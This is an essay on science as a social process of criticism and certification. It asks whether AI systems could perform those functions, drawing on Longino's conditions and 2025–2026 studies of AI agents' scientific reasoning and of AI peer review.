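# Science as a Social Process of Criticism and Consensus, and Whether It Can Be Automated

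## What it means to call science a social process

Science is organised inquiry into how the world works, and people do it in groups. Researchers train under other researchers, publish in journals that their colleagues edit, and build on results they have never checked themselves. The philosophers and sociologists who call science a social process also argue that whether a claim becomes scientific knowledge depends partly on whether other people attack it, repeat the experiment behind it, teach it to students or ignore it. Researchers in social epistemology, the field concerned with how knowledge depends on other people, groups and institutions, study how far this is true.

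In June, the journal Science (2026) reported that developers of AI models boast that their models will soon surpass theoretical physicists, astrophysicists and cosmologists. Whether such a model would be doing science, or only part of it, depends on what the other people in science contribute.

### Discovery and certification

Discovery happens when somebody arrives at a scientific claim and has grounds for it. Certification is the separate process by which a community comes to treat the claim as established, so that researchers can use it in later work without arguing for it again. The sociologist Robert Merton saw certification as central to science: "The institutional goal of science is the extension of certified knowledge."

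Scientists may accept a result only many years after it is published. Gregor Mendel, a friar in Moravia, crossed pea plants and counted how traits reappeared in later generations. In 1866 he published the ratios and explained them by proposing that each parent passes on discrete factors. Hardly anyone took up the work. In 1900 botanists who had reached similar results came upon his paper, and it soon became a founding document of genetics, though nothing in it had changed.

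In *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Downes discusses the sociologist Augustine Brannigan's stronger reading of the case. On that reading, Mendel's work became a significant discovery only when modern biology had a place for it, and nobody can separate the mental act of discovering from the group's acceptance. This seems too strong. If acceptance made the discovery, the botanists of 1900 would have had nothing to find. Still, Brannigan has a point about the word "discovery", which is often a title that a community awards after the fact. Stories about great discoverers tend to leave out the people who awarded it.

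Certification does not guarantee truth, because a scientific community can settle quickly on a mistaken claim or be slow to accept a sound one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes how the view that acid causes peptic ulcers prevailed in medicine until a new staining method showed the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*.

AI makes the distinction matter more because it can speed up the production of claims without speeding up their certification. *Science* described AI tools that make professional-seeming papers so easy to produce that they threaten to overwhelm journals and reviewers. *AI All The Way Down*, a chapter on the future of quantitative social science, similarly warns that people will soon be unable to evaluate AI output at the scale machines can produce it, and may be unable already. Unless machines take over some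 of the evaluation, the backlog of unexamined claims will grow.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest strand concerns criticism. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that because human faculties are fallible, only open discussion can assure people that their beliefs are justified. Charles Sanders Peirce held that truth is attainable, but that only a community of inquirers, not an individual, can hope to reach it. In the twentieth century, Karl Popper argued that science progresses through criticism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which he used the term. The first is logical: if a hypothesis implies an observation that turns out to be false, the hypothesis is false. A lone reasoner can draw that inference. The second is social, and involves scientists looking for observations and inconsistencies that would refute one another's theories.

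From the 1940s on, Merton studied the norms that hold such a community together. His four norms are communism (scientists share their results), universalism (they judge a claim regardless of who makes it), disinterestedness and organised scepticism. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compared the scientific community to a market because each researcher adjusts to what the others publish and no central authority decides what is true. He called this community the Republic of Science.

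Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gave the scientific community a larger role in explaining the content of science. Kuhn argued that a field works within a paradigm, a set of shared examples, methods and standards, and that the standards for distinguishing a real solution from speculation can change when the paradigm does. A generation of sociologists, including Barry Barnes, David Bloor, Harry Collins and Steven Shapin, went further. In their field, the sociology of scientific knowledge, they tried to explain why scientists accept an idea by examining all the causes, including professional interests and political ideology, without privileging the official evidence. Other researchers observed scientists at work. Karin Knorr Cetina spent a year observing a plant science laboratory at Berkeley, and Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar studied a neuroendocrinology laboratory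 at the Salk Institute as anthropologists would.

Many philosophers took this work as an attack on the rationality of science, but Helen Longino drew a different conclusion. She argued that data count as evidence for a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, which often go unnoticed. A seashell on a mountaintop is evidence that the rock once lay under the sea, but only for someone who assumes that shells come from sea creatures and that no traveller carried this one up. Since people can hardly examine assumptions they don't know they are making, Longino argued that objectivity comes from the members of a community criticizing one another, under conditions that she specified.

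### What the community does

Together, these traditions credit the community with seven functions. Criticism is the search for faults in a claim or in the assumptions behind it. Peer review is criticism organized by an institution, in which an editor or funding body asks other specialists to judge work before publishing or funding it. In replication, other researchers repeat an experiment, often with small changes, to see whether the result holds. Mathematicians instead rely on proof, a chain of steps that an author lays out for others to check.

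Trust means accepting what other researchers report without checking it, which scientists do a great deal. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that in a large particle physics experiment, each specialist relies on measurements and calculations that she cannot evaluate, so no participant fully understands the evidence for the final result. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence. Credit is the recognition that researchers earn for their contributions. It brings them grants, jobs and prizes, so it affects what they choose to work on. Consensus is agreement on a claim across a research community, whether or not the agreement is well founded.

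The functions depend on one another. David Hull, a philosopher of biology, argued that scientists report honestly because cheating could lose them their reputation, and with it grants and collaborators. But this deters cheating only if scientists expect to be caught, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies by John Ioannidis and collaborators that found replication attempts are infrequent and contradicted results persist in the literature. When few people try to replicate results, credit does less to keep researchers honest, and scientists have less reason to trust what others publish. Automating one of these functions is therefore likely to affect the others.

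### Language models, agents and copies

"AI" is a loose term. M. J. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, uses it for predictive machine learning, automated transcription, programs that generate images and text, and chatbots. The systems that most sharply raise the question of whether science can be automated are built on language models.

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, the program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and a procedure adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, but the context changes from one use to the next. The context consists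 of the instructions, documents and earlier output that the model processes when it generates a reply.

An agent is a model that developers have set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as code and search. The model writes a request, for instance to run a statistical program. Ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's context, and the process repeats until the task is finished. *The Science of Quantitative Social Science in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes how two such products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can develop a research design for a social scientist, survey the literature, look for data, run the analysis and write the report.

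A model's weights are a file, so whoever holds them can run copies of the model on as many machines as they can afford. The copies start out the same and later differ only through their contexts, their tools and the randomness in how they generate text.

Whether a thousand copies of a model count as a thousand researchers depends on the purpose of the count. For getting through work, they more or less do, since they can read a thousand papers at once, and none has access to what another has read unless software passes it on. They seem to count for less as independent judges. Suppose that training has left the model with a false belief about how a chemical reagent behaves, and that a thousand copies referee a paper whose result depends on that belief. Most will probably miss the error, and the thousandth approval will add almost nothing to the first. These are correlated errors, which several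 judges make together because the errors share a cause. Human referees make them too, especially if they trained in the same laboratory, but they have also had different teachers and different failed experiments. An operator can make the copies differ by giving one the raw data and telling another to attack the paper, but whether this can replace a different education has to be tested by experiment. How to count copies when assigning blame and credit is less clear still, because nobody has settled whether the copy, the model or the company is responsible for a bad review.

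Three candidates might perform the seven functions. The simplest is a single AI system, either one model or one agent built on it, that works on a problem with nothing else to check its result. The second is an AI research community, a population of agents that propose, criticise, review and build on one another's research under shared rules. These agents may be copies of one model or run on several models from different developers. If they are copies, the community may not really differ from a single system, for the reasons just given. The third is a mixed community, a research community of people in which AI systems do part of the research, reviewing or checking.

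In a scientific community that includes both people and machines, much depends on what role the machines have. The Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science*, a report on a seminar series, contrasts a tool, which extends the agency of the person using it, with a citizen of Polanyi's republic, who exercises judgement and helps to reshape its norms. An editor who uses a model to check a manuscript for arithmetic errors is using it as a tool. If the editor lets the model's assessment determine what gets published, the model has taken over part of the certification.

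### Two opposed theses

The disagreement over automation rests on two views of why science has these social functions. According to the constitutive thesis, they are part of what science is, so no single system could perform them alone, just as no single voter, however well informed, can hold an election. According to the remedy thesis, they compensate for human limits, and a better reasoner would not need them.

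The constitutive thesis is most fully developed in work like Longino's, where discussion among inquirers turns opinion into knowledge. In *The Death Of The Scientist*, Sara Imari Walker argues for a related view from physics. She writes that something that exists in only one mind and cannot be shared cannot become scientific knowledge, since science requires people to verify one another's observations and build a consensus over generations. She also thinks that proposals to automate peer review rest on a misunderstanding, because reviewers not only check facts but also debate a work and help shape how it enters the literature. In *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, the philosopher Alessandra Buccella (2026) holds that researchers create knowledge through skilled practice, debate and agreed standards, and that trying to automate the whole process would turn science into a caricature of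 itself.

Both writers defend two claims, that scientific knowledge needs a community and that the community has to be human. The second does not follow from the first. Someone could accept the first claim, rule out a single AI system, and still allow that a population of AI systems might do science. Downes, who argued as strongly as anyone that discovery is social, saw no obstacle in principle to a computer model of several interacting discoverers. In support of the second claim, Buccella argues that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, could not have succeeded without the structures that human researchers had already worked out. That is true, but every doctoral student depends on earlier work in the same way. Her stronger argument is that the authority of science rests on shared human goals and experiences, which bear on what is worth knowing and what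 should count as good enough evidence.

The remedy thesis can start from Mill's premise that people need critics because their faculties are fallible. If so, a system with less fallible faculties needs fewer critics. The same reasoning extends to the scientific community's other functions. Researchers replicate because colleagues make mistakes and sometimes cheat, they trust one another because nobody can master every specialism, and they compete for credit because they have careers. On this view, a system that had mastered every specialism, had no career and could judge its own errors impartially would hardly need the community. Some philosophers hold a compatible view of human science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman, Susan Haack and Larry Laudan treat public knowledge as the sum of many individuals' sound judgements, to which interaction between those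 individuals contributes nothing essential.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, implemented this individualism in computer programs. His group's BACON programs used simple rules to search tables of numbers for laws. One rule was to consider the ratio of two quantities if they rise together, and another was to consider their product if one rises as the other falls. For example, a planet's distance from the sun, D, and the time it takes to complete one orbit, P, rise together, so the program forms D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. Since D²/P rises as D/P falls, the program multiplies those two to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. Simon believed such programs supplied mechanisms sufficient to account for scientific discovery.

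BACON, however, was given a table that already held the right two columns, and it did not have to persuade anyone. In *Simulating What?*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2011) objected that it is immensely confusing to simulate one small aspect of science, as BACON did, and then announce a machine that can "do science". Downes found a similar gap in KEKADA, a later program that modelled how the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered the ornithine cycle, by which the liver makes urea. For much of that work, Krebs's assistant, Kurt Henseleit, ran all the experiments and kept the notebooks while Krebs pursued the theory, so a model of one mind cannot show how the discovery came about.

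None of this refutes the remedy thesis, because its defenders can answer that Krebs needed Henseleit only because he could not do all the work himself. The harder question for them is whether the limits are peculiar to humans. Longino described a gap between data and hypotheses, and any reasoner with finite evidence faces it. More memory and speed alone will not lead a system to find an assumption it has no reason to look for.

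Defenders of the constitutive thesis have to avoid making it true by definition. If "scientific knowledge" simply means what a community has certified, then a lone system trivially cannot produce it, but that is no concern of a patient who needs a drug that works. Their best reply is that the patient also needs some reason to think the drug works. Even if a system never erred, other people would still need a way to tell it apart from one that did. Certification may therefore both remove errors from a claim and give people who did not make the claim grounds for relying on it. A better reasoner might need less help removing errors, but it is much harder to see how it could provide those grounds alone.

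## Whether one system can supply its own criticism

Helen Longino's case for the constitutive thesis in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) concerns people. Whether it also rules out a single AI system supplying its own criticism depends on what counts as a critic.

### From data to critics

Longino explains in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* that the gap between data and hypotheses arises because the two often describe different things. The data may be correlations, for instance, while the hypothesis asserts a cause. In particle physics, the data are detector signals, and the theory is about particles that physicists can study only through such instruments. Logic alone does not connect the two descriptions, so physicists rely on background assumptions, including a theory of how the detector works.

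Researchers with different background assumptions can treat the same data as evidence for different hypotheses without any of them reasoning badly. They can defend an assumption with further evidence, but that evidence rests on assumptions too. On Longino's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, they eventually reach assumptions for which nobody has evidence. At that point a researcher's politics, metaphysics or taste can determine which assumptions she accepts without her noticing.

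Longino's remedy of mutual criticism works only if some of the critics don't share the assumption at issue, because a researcher will probably see an assumption that all her colleagues hold as a plain fact. Longino claims that, under the right conditions, criticism keeps any set of assumptions from dominating "simply by virtue of its commonality or invisibility". The philosopher Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, quotes a stronger claim she made in 1990, that applying scientific method "requires by its very nature the participation of two or more individuals". If she is right, a lone machine cannot apply scientific method.

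Even a machine fast enough to follow every chain of deduction would have to decide which ones to believe. In *The Fate of Knowledge*, Longino (2001) responds to a version of the idea that deduction is enough when she discusses Popper's logical sense of criticism. She objects that many different assumptions can link one theory to one set of data. This leaves many chains of reasoning to follow, and in practice people's circumstances, not logic, determine which one they follow.

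### Four conditions on a community

Longino argues that a community's consensus counts as knowledge only if the community meets four conditions. Discussion among colleagues isn't enough, since they may agree only because the senior member bullies the rest.

The community needs venues, which are publicly recognised places, usually journals and conferences, for criticising evidence, methods and assumptions. It must also show uptake, meaning that its beliefs change over time in response to criticism. A field that publishes a refutation but keeps teaching the refuted result fails this condition. According to Havstad and Brown, in *What STS and Philosophy of Science Can Offer Each Other*, Longino looks for uptake in things such as textbooks, funding and awards.

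Critics also need public standards to appeal to. A complaint that a drug trial had no control group has force because the people who ran the trial say they care about control groups. A community can criticize its standards too, but it can question some of them only while it holds others fixed.

Finally, there must be tempered equality of intellectual authority. Agreement must not come from political or economic power, or from shutting out dissenting perspectives. Kitcher (2002) illustrates the danger in *The Third Way*. Before the 1970s, primatologists who studied dominance concentrated on aggression among males. Women then entered the field in significant numbers and paid attention to different events. They showed, among other things, that apparently subordinate males could have considerable reproductive success by befriending females.

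The equality is tempered because training and past record still count, and because people can lose their standing by failing to answer criticism. Goldman objected that Longino weakened the condition by restricting it to "qualified practitioners" and did not elaborate on the restriction. Wray thinks that Goldman misunderstood her, and Longino says that the condition imposes duties of inclusion without giving everyone equal authority on every matter. That answers the charge of naivety, but somebody still has to decide who is qualified. Many people share that decision in a human field, whereas the developer makes it for a machine with internal critics.

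### What makes a critic different

Longino's 1990 sentence is about the number of individuals, but her argument depends on their assumptions. Two physicists who learned the same things from the same teacher may each be unable to see what the other has missed. But a biologist who retrains as a statistician may reread one of her old papers and find an assumption she did not know she had made. She has then supplied both the claim and the criticism. Her retraining took years and was done by other people, but Longino's argument does not require the critic to be a different person from the author.

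Separate people are useful as critics because they usually also differ in training and interests. Different training is the most obvious source of different assumptions, while interests affect how hard a critic tries. A rival who will look good if a claim fails has a reason to keep searching for faults after a neutral reader would have stopped. Longino similarly argues against Popper that the logical relations between theories are fixed, so somebody has to confront one theory with another. A developer can instruct a copy of a model to attack a claim as a rival would, but the copy gains nothing if the claim fails. That may matter less than it seems, because the copy also has no reputation to protect and no reason to go easy on a friend.

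A separate laboratory is harder to replace. Havstad and Brown accuse many philosophers of science of "seminar-room idealism", the assumption that the ideal setting for inquiry is a lively department seminar, and they think Longino's conditions give too much weight to discussion and too little to equipment. They draw on Bruno Latour, who observed that a determined dissenter eventually runs out of arguments and has to build her own laboratory. They point out that a competitor who can read a published paper but cannot obtain the enzyme used in the experiment cannot properly challenge the result. Similarly, if several critics inside one machine depend on a single dataset or instrument, they can question it but have no independent way to settle the question, even if their assumptions differ.

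A critic therefore needs assumptions that differ from the author's where the author is wrong, and often some access to the world that does not depend on the author. Neither requires a separate body or education as such, and an AI system could have both, although copying a model would not provide them.

### One system with several critics

Suppose a developer runs one copy of a model as the researcher and several others as critics. Each critic gets different instructions and documents, and software holds back the final report until the researcher copy has answered every objection.

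The critics could post objections to a shared log, but Longino asks for publicly recognised venues. She also says that anyone may evaluate work by the community's standards, including people who do not share all of them. To meet these conditions fully, the developer would have to publish the log and let outsiders respond, so the system would no longer supply all its own criticism.

The developer could also write down standards for the critics to apply. If the system is allowed to revise them, as a scientific community is, it could lower them to let a weak claim pass. When human fields do this, researchers in neighbouring fields can object, but a closed system has no outside critics to do so.

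Uptake is difficult for a different reason. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so an objection can lead the model to revise its report without changing what it will produce next time. We would not say a scientist had taken up a criticism if she accepted it one day and had to be persuaded again the next. Saved notes or further training could solve this, so it looks like an engineering problem.

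Tempered equality is the hardest of the four to meet. The developer's software determines which critics run and how much their objections count. No critic represents a perspective that is missing from both the training data and the instructions. Copies of one model are also likely to share errors, as the previous section explained.

Even so, there is a good case that one system could supply its own criticism. A model trained on the writings of many fields and schools can produce objections that no single laboratory would come up with. It can also write an argument out as a deduction and list every premise needed to make it valid, which people rarely have the patience to do. If the argument is that a seashell on a mountaintop shows there was once a sea there, the list will include the premise that no traveller carried the shell up. The system can identify this assumption without anyone who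 doubts it. Goldman, who locates rationality in sound individual reasoning, would have no reason to think a second reasoner essential here.

The primatologists' work is a problem for this method. The older arguments about dominance didn't need a premise that friendships with females were irrelevant, because observers watching for male aggression had little reason to record those friendships. Even a perfect audit of the arguments would have missed the omission, because it would have relied on the same data. Finding it took someone who watched the animals with different expectations. This seems to me the best reason to doubt that a system can criticise itself adequately by reasoning alone. A single system might still be able to do it, but it would have to vary how it observes as well as how it argues. A machine that observed the animals under thousands of different instructions, for example,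 might have noticed the friendships.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miriam Solomon, a philosopher who also takes science to be social, holds that a community can be rational even when its members are not, provided that their biases are suitably distributed and that it accepts theories with all the empirical successes or with successes no rival can match. A researcher who clings to a theory keeps its successes in view, so any theory the whole community eventually accepts has to explain them. On this account, discussion matters less than having members with different commitments, and one operator could in principle give copies of a model different commitments. But the operator would have to know which biases to distribute, whereas a human community gets many of them from its members' different lives.

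Kitcher presses Longino on what including more voices is meant to achieve, and he separates two problems. The Millian Problem, named after John Stuart Mill, arises when a community excludes some people and so never considers the hypothesis they would have proposed. The Interest Problem arises when accepted hypotheses are accurate but serve only some people's concerns. His example is biomedical research that favours the diseases of affluent countries over infectious diseases that kill vast numbers elsewhere. A system with varied internal critics might do well on the Millian Problem, because a machine can propose hypotheses. It would help much less with the Interest Problem. A copy of the system instructed to speak for neglected patients might argue their case well, but the patients would still have no influence over how research money is spent.

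Alessandra Buccella's case against automating science is relevant to both problems. She made it after the Trump administration announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025, an initiative to train AI agents on federal scientific data to test hypotheses and automate research. Buccella argues that AI models do not learn directly from the world, because human designers have to tell them what it is like by constructing the datasets. If so, every critic derived from one model starts from the same selection of data, which none of them helped to make. This is a serious objection to a program that works only from a fixed dataset, but it is weaker against an agent that operates an instrument, since the readings can contradict what the model would predict from its training data.

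Her appeal to shared human goals and to standards informed by social and political values supports giving humans a role in setting those standards. It gives less support to the claim that only a human can find faults in an argument.

Wray reports Kitcher's objection that Longino ties truth to acceptance and so ends up a relativist. This objection applies especially to machines, because if he were right, a developer could manufacture knowledge by getting enough of a system's internal critics to agree. But Longino also requires the content of knowledge to conform to what it is about, so a system could satisfy all four of her conditions and still be wrong about the reagent in the flask.

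### How current agents treat contrary evidence

Experiments can test how present systems respond to contrary evidence. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as simulating a molecular system or operating a live atomic force microscope, had a well-defined path to the answer. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as when identifying unknown ions in a solution or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. Planning the synthesis of a target molecule fell in between.

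The researchers paired each of three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that formats a model's instructions, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. One scaffold, ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning along with its requests. The researchers studied a sample of these written records, called traces, to see how the agents reasoned.

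Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the annotation. It first labelled steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments to an answer. It then linked related steps, such as when evidence informed a judgement or contradicted a hypothesis, and backed every label and link with a quotation from the trace. The researchers searched the resulting graph for predefined patterns. For example, evidence counted as ignored if it had no link to any later judgement or hypothesis.

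| Pattern | Share of traces containing it |
|---|---|
| Agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| Agent gathers evidence and does not use it | 68% |
| Agent forms a hypothesis from evidence | 65% |
| Agent leaves a claim untested | 53% |
| Agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Agent brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures count traces, so an agent that used nearly all of its results and neglected one could still fall into the 68%. The rate of unused evidence was highest, at 82%, in the domains with a well-defined path. These include the domains where the agents performed best, so some of the neglect was probably harmless. The 26% for belief revision is a share of all traces, not of refuted beliefs, and an agent whose first hypothesis was correct had nothing to revise. The patterns come partly from ideals such as Popper's, which working chemists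 may not live up to either.

Individual traces are more damaging. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a structure for an unknown compound and simulated its spectrum. The simulation gave six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote that its proposed structure was therefore wrong, but submitted it anyway because simulations can have errors. It produced the criticism but lacked what Longino calls uptake. In another trace, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file while setting up a simulation. It went through six hypotheses over several failures and never corrected the original mistake.

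Self-correction in the strict sense means finding one's own errors without outside feedback. These agents had an easier task because the spectra and error messages came from outside the model. An agent that disregards a contradiction it has already written down seems unlikely to reliably find an error that nothing in its context contradicts.

Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of a successful attempt and let them continue. One or two steps were enough to improve results in machine-learning tasks. On the harder tasks of identifying ions, working out structures and planning syntheses, the agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. Their answers also varied between attempts. On the ion and structure tasks, the chance that every attempt would succeed fell below 5% within four to six attempts. A system could treat disagreement between its own runs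 as a warning, but it would still have to find out which run to believe.

The researchers conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot repair these failures. In their statistical model, the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while the models' reasoning ability, measured with separate test questions, accounted for 41.4%. But both scaffolds were simple. Neither included debate between agents or delegation to specialists, and each agent had only 20 to 40 calls to the model per task. The study therefore shows how a system behaves without internal critics, but it did not measure how much such critics would help. The models are also more than a year old.

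The annotation results are somewhat encouraging. On a sample of 25 traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels agreed with human experts' 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. The same model had passed over contradictions while solving problems, but as an annotator it supplied much of the criticism by producing the labels that exposed them. It had considerable help, since an expert decided what counted as a fault and repeatedly revised the instructions and labels until the annotations matched the expert's own reading of the traces.

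## Peer review carried out by machines

The philosopher Carole Lee notes in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (2026) that journals such as *Science* adopted peer review in the mid-twentieth century to manage their editors' workload. Peer review now does several jobs, and a machine might do some well and others poorly.

### Four jobs in one report

Reviewers catch errors, such as a statistical test that does not suit the data. They help authors improve a paper by suggesting a further experiment or a clearer argument. They help editors rank the paper against others competing for the same space. Their approval also gives the paper standing. Once a journal accepts it, other researchers cite it more readily and hiring committees count it.

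Peer review can do one of these jobs without doing the others. A paper can be free of errors but too dull to publish, and a rejected author can still get good advice. Giving a paper standing is the job closest to certification, but publication does not complete certification, as the neglect of Mendel's published paper shows.

Some reviewers already pass the work to machines unofficially. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that the editors of *Organization Science* ran an AI detector over their journal's reviews and found some use of AI in more than 30% of them. Jessica Hullman's *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* describes similar signs at ICLR, a machine-learning conference that allowed only limited and disclosed use.

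### Catching errors

The largest official trial took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major AI research conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones.

Their system reviews a paper in stages. Five prompts direct a language model to look for faults in the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model can run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafts a review, criticises its own draft and revises it. An automated critic checked each finished review, and people inspected its critical judgements. The organisers generated all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper.

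Biswas and colleagues tested how many faults the system misses by having a language model plant 783 faults in accepted papers from the previous year's conference. Another model judged whether each review identified the planted fault. As a baseline, the researchers also asked for a review with a single prompt.

| Kind of planted fault | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
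| Story (how the paper frames its problem) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Most of the improvement came before the system criticised its own draft. The stages that each targeted one kind of fault found 61% of the faults without the later steps, so the gain seems to come more from narrow questions and tools than from self-criticism. The stage that targeted significance found 53% of the faults of that kind, but the finished reviews contained only 45% because some were left out of the final text.

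The system still missed more than a third of the faults. No human referees took the same test, so it is unclear whether they would have missed more or fewer. Planted faults also can't represent everything that goes wrong in research. A model plants a fault by changing what a paper says, but some faults come from what researchers failed to observe or record, as when early primatologists left friendships out of their observations.

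A detection rate also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would get a perfect score. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) addresses this with a benchmark that includes clean papers. It has 45 copies with planted errors and 15 without in each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning. An AI agent checks reviews of the clean copies for mistaken objections, and three models from different developers vote on whether a review found each planted error. The three models were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 cases, though they could agree and still be wrong if they tend to make the same mistakes.

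Machines also catch mistakes that nobody planted. In October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference at which AI agents were the main authors of the papers and also reviewed them. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a submission whose abstract did not match its contents, which all three AI reviewers noticed. A separate program searched the web for every reference in every paper, which few human referees would have the patience to do. It flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 142 of the 253 complete submissions.

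### Improving a paper

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared an AI model with human referees working under unusually good conditions. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside specialists to comment on anonymised drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. The sample included all 124 eligible papers and 134 reviews, because ten papers had two. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

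Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper once under each of two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the manuscript, the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written for an AI agent and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the reviews, so that the judge and the AI reviewer came from different developers. GPT-5.5 saw each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if the model preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

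Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that the AI review won every overall comparison. GPT-5.5 made those choices without seeing the papers, so a review could have won by sounding right. When King and Worthington repeated the test with the manuscript attached, the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs and the human review won none. They also asked three former journal editors to judge ten pairs each, without telling them that a model had written one review in each pair. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the editors' choices suggest that GPT-5.5 was not simply favouring machine-written reviews.

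The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. They still did better when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. So neither length nor style seems to explain the result.

This is strong evidence that a model can write the better report on a draft, but weaker evidence about what happens to the draft afterwards. King and Worthington did not measure whether the authors' revisions improved their papers, or how a general switch to AI reviewing would affect science. The rate of incorrect claims is also only a partial measure of accuracy, because a review can describe a manuscript correctly throughout and still miss a fatal flaw.

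Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite two from 2026, one favouring human reviewers and the other favouring AI. In the first, human reviewers of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the second, two editors at a cardiology journal compared human reviews of 40 manuscripts with reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, without knowing which were which, and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The choice of model may explain some of the conflict, but the studies also measured different things, and a clear, well-organised review can please an editor even if it raises fewer points.

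Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had expert scientists judge reviews point by point. Their project page, *CMU Paper Reviewer*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. At least one human reviewer did better than the model on the rest, a slight majority. This result is compatible with King and Worthington's, because beating the best of several referees is harder than beating one.

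At AAAI-26, Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior committee members who made decisions. In 5,834 responses, participants rated their agreement with statements about human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest difference (0.67 points) in identifying technical errors. They also scored higher for suggesting improvements to research design. But respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues and contained more technical errors than the human reviews.

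That last finding is hard to reconcile with the low rate of incorrect claims at rapidPeer. The AAAI system ran in 2025 on earlier models and misread some equations and tables, which may explain the difference. The survey was also open to bias in both directions, since respondents knew which review came from a machine and chose whether to answer. Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Authors who want to improve a paper therefore have good reason to get both human and AI reviews.

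### Ranking papers

A reviewer can do all of this without deciding which papers are better. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal, and the AAAI organisers set up their system to give no scores or recommendations. The most common complaint in written comments on the AAAI pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact badly.

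Agents4Science used machines to rank papers. Of its 315 submissions, 253 were complete, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored these from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48 after considering both the AI and human reviews.

The three models' average scores differed widely, at 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini. Anand reanalysed the published reviews and put the average disagreement on a paper at 2.4 points. According to the accompanying slides, *Research Analysis*, the scores for 49% of papers were at least three points apart. Anand used AI tools to collect and analyse the data, so these figures are best taken as approximate.

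Differences in generosity would be easy to correct, because subtracting two points from every Gemini score leaves the order of its papers unchanged. The correlation between the models' scores ignores such shifts, so it is a better measure of agreement. It averaged 0.48, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 that they have no linear relation. One model's scores therefore account for roughly a quarter of the variation in another's (0.48 squared is about 0.23), even though the organisers had adjusted the models' instructions to match human scores on papers from earlier conferences. Human referees also agree poorly, but no paper at Agents4Science had more than one human reviewer, so its results cannot be used to determine which group is less consistent.

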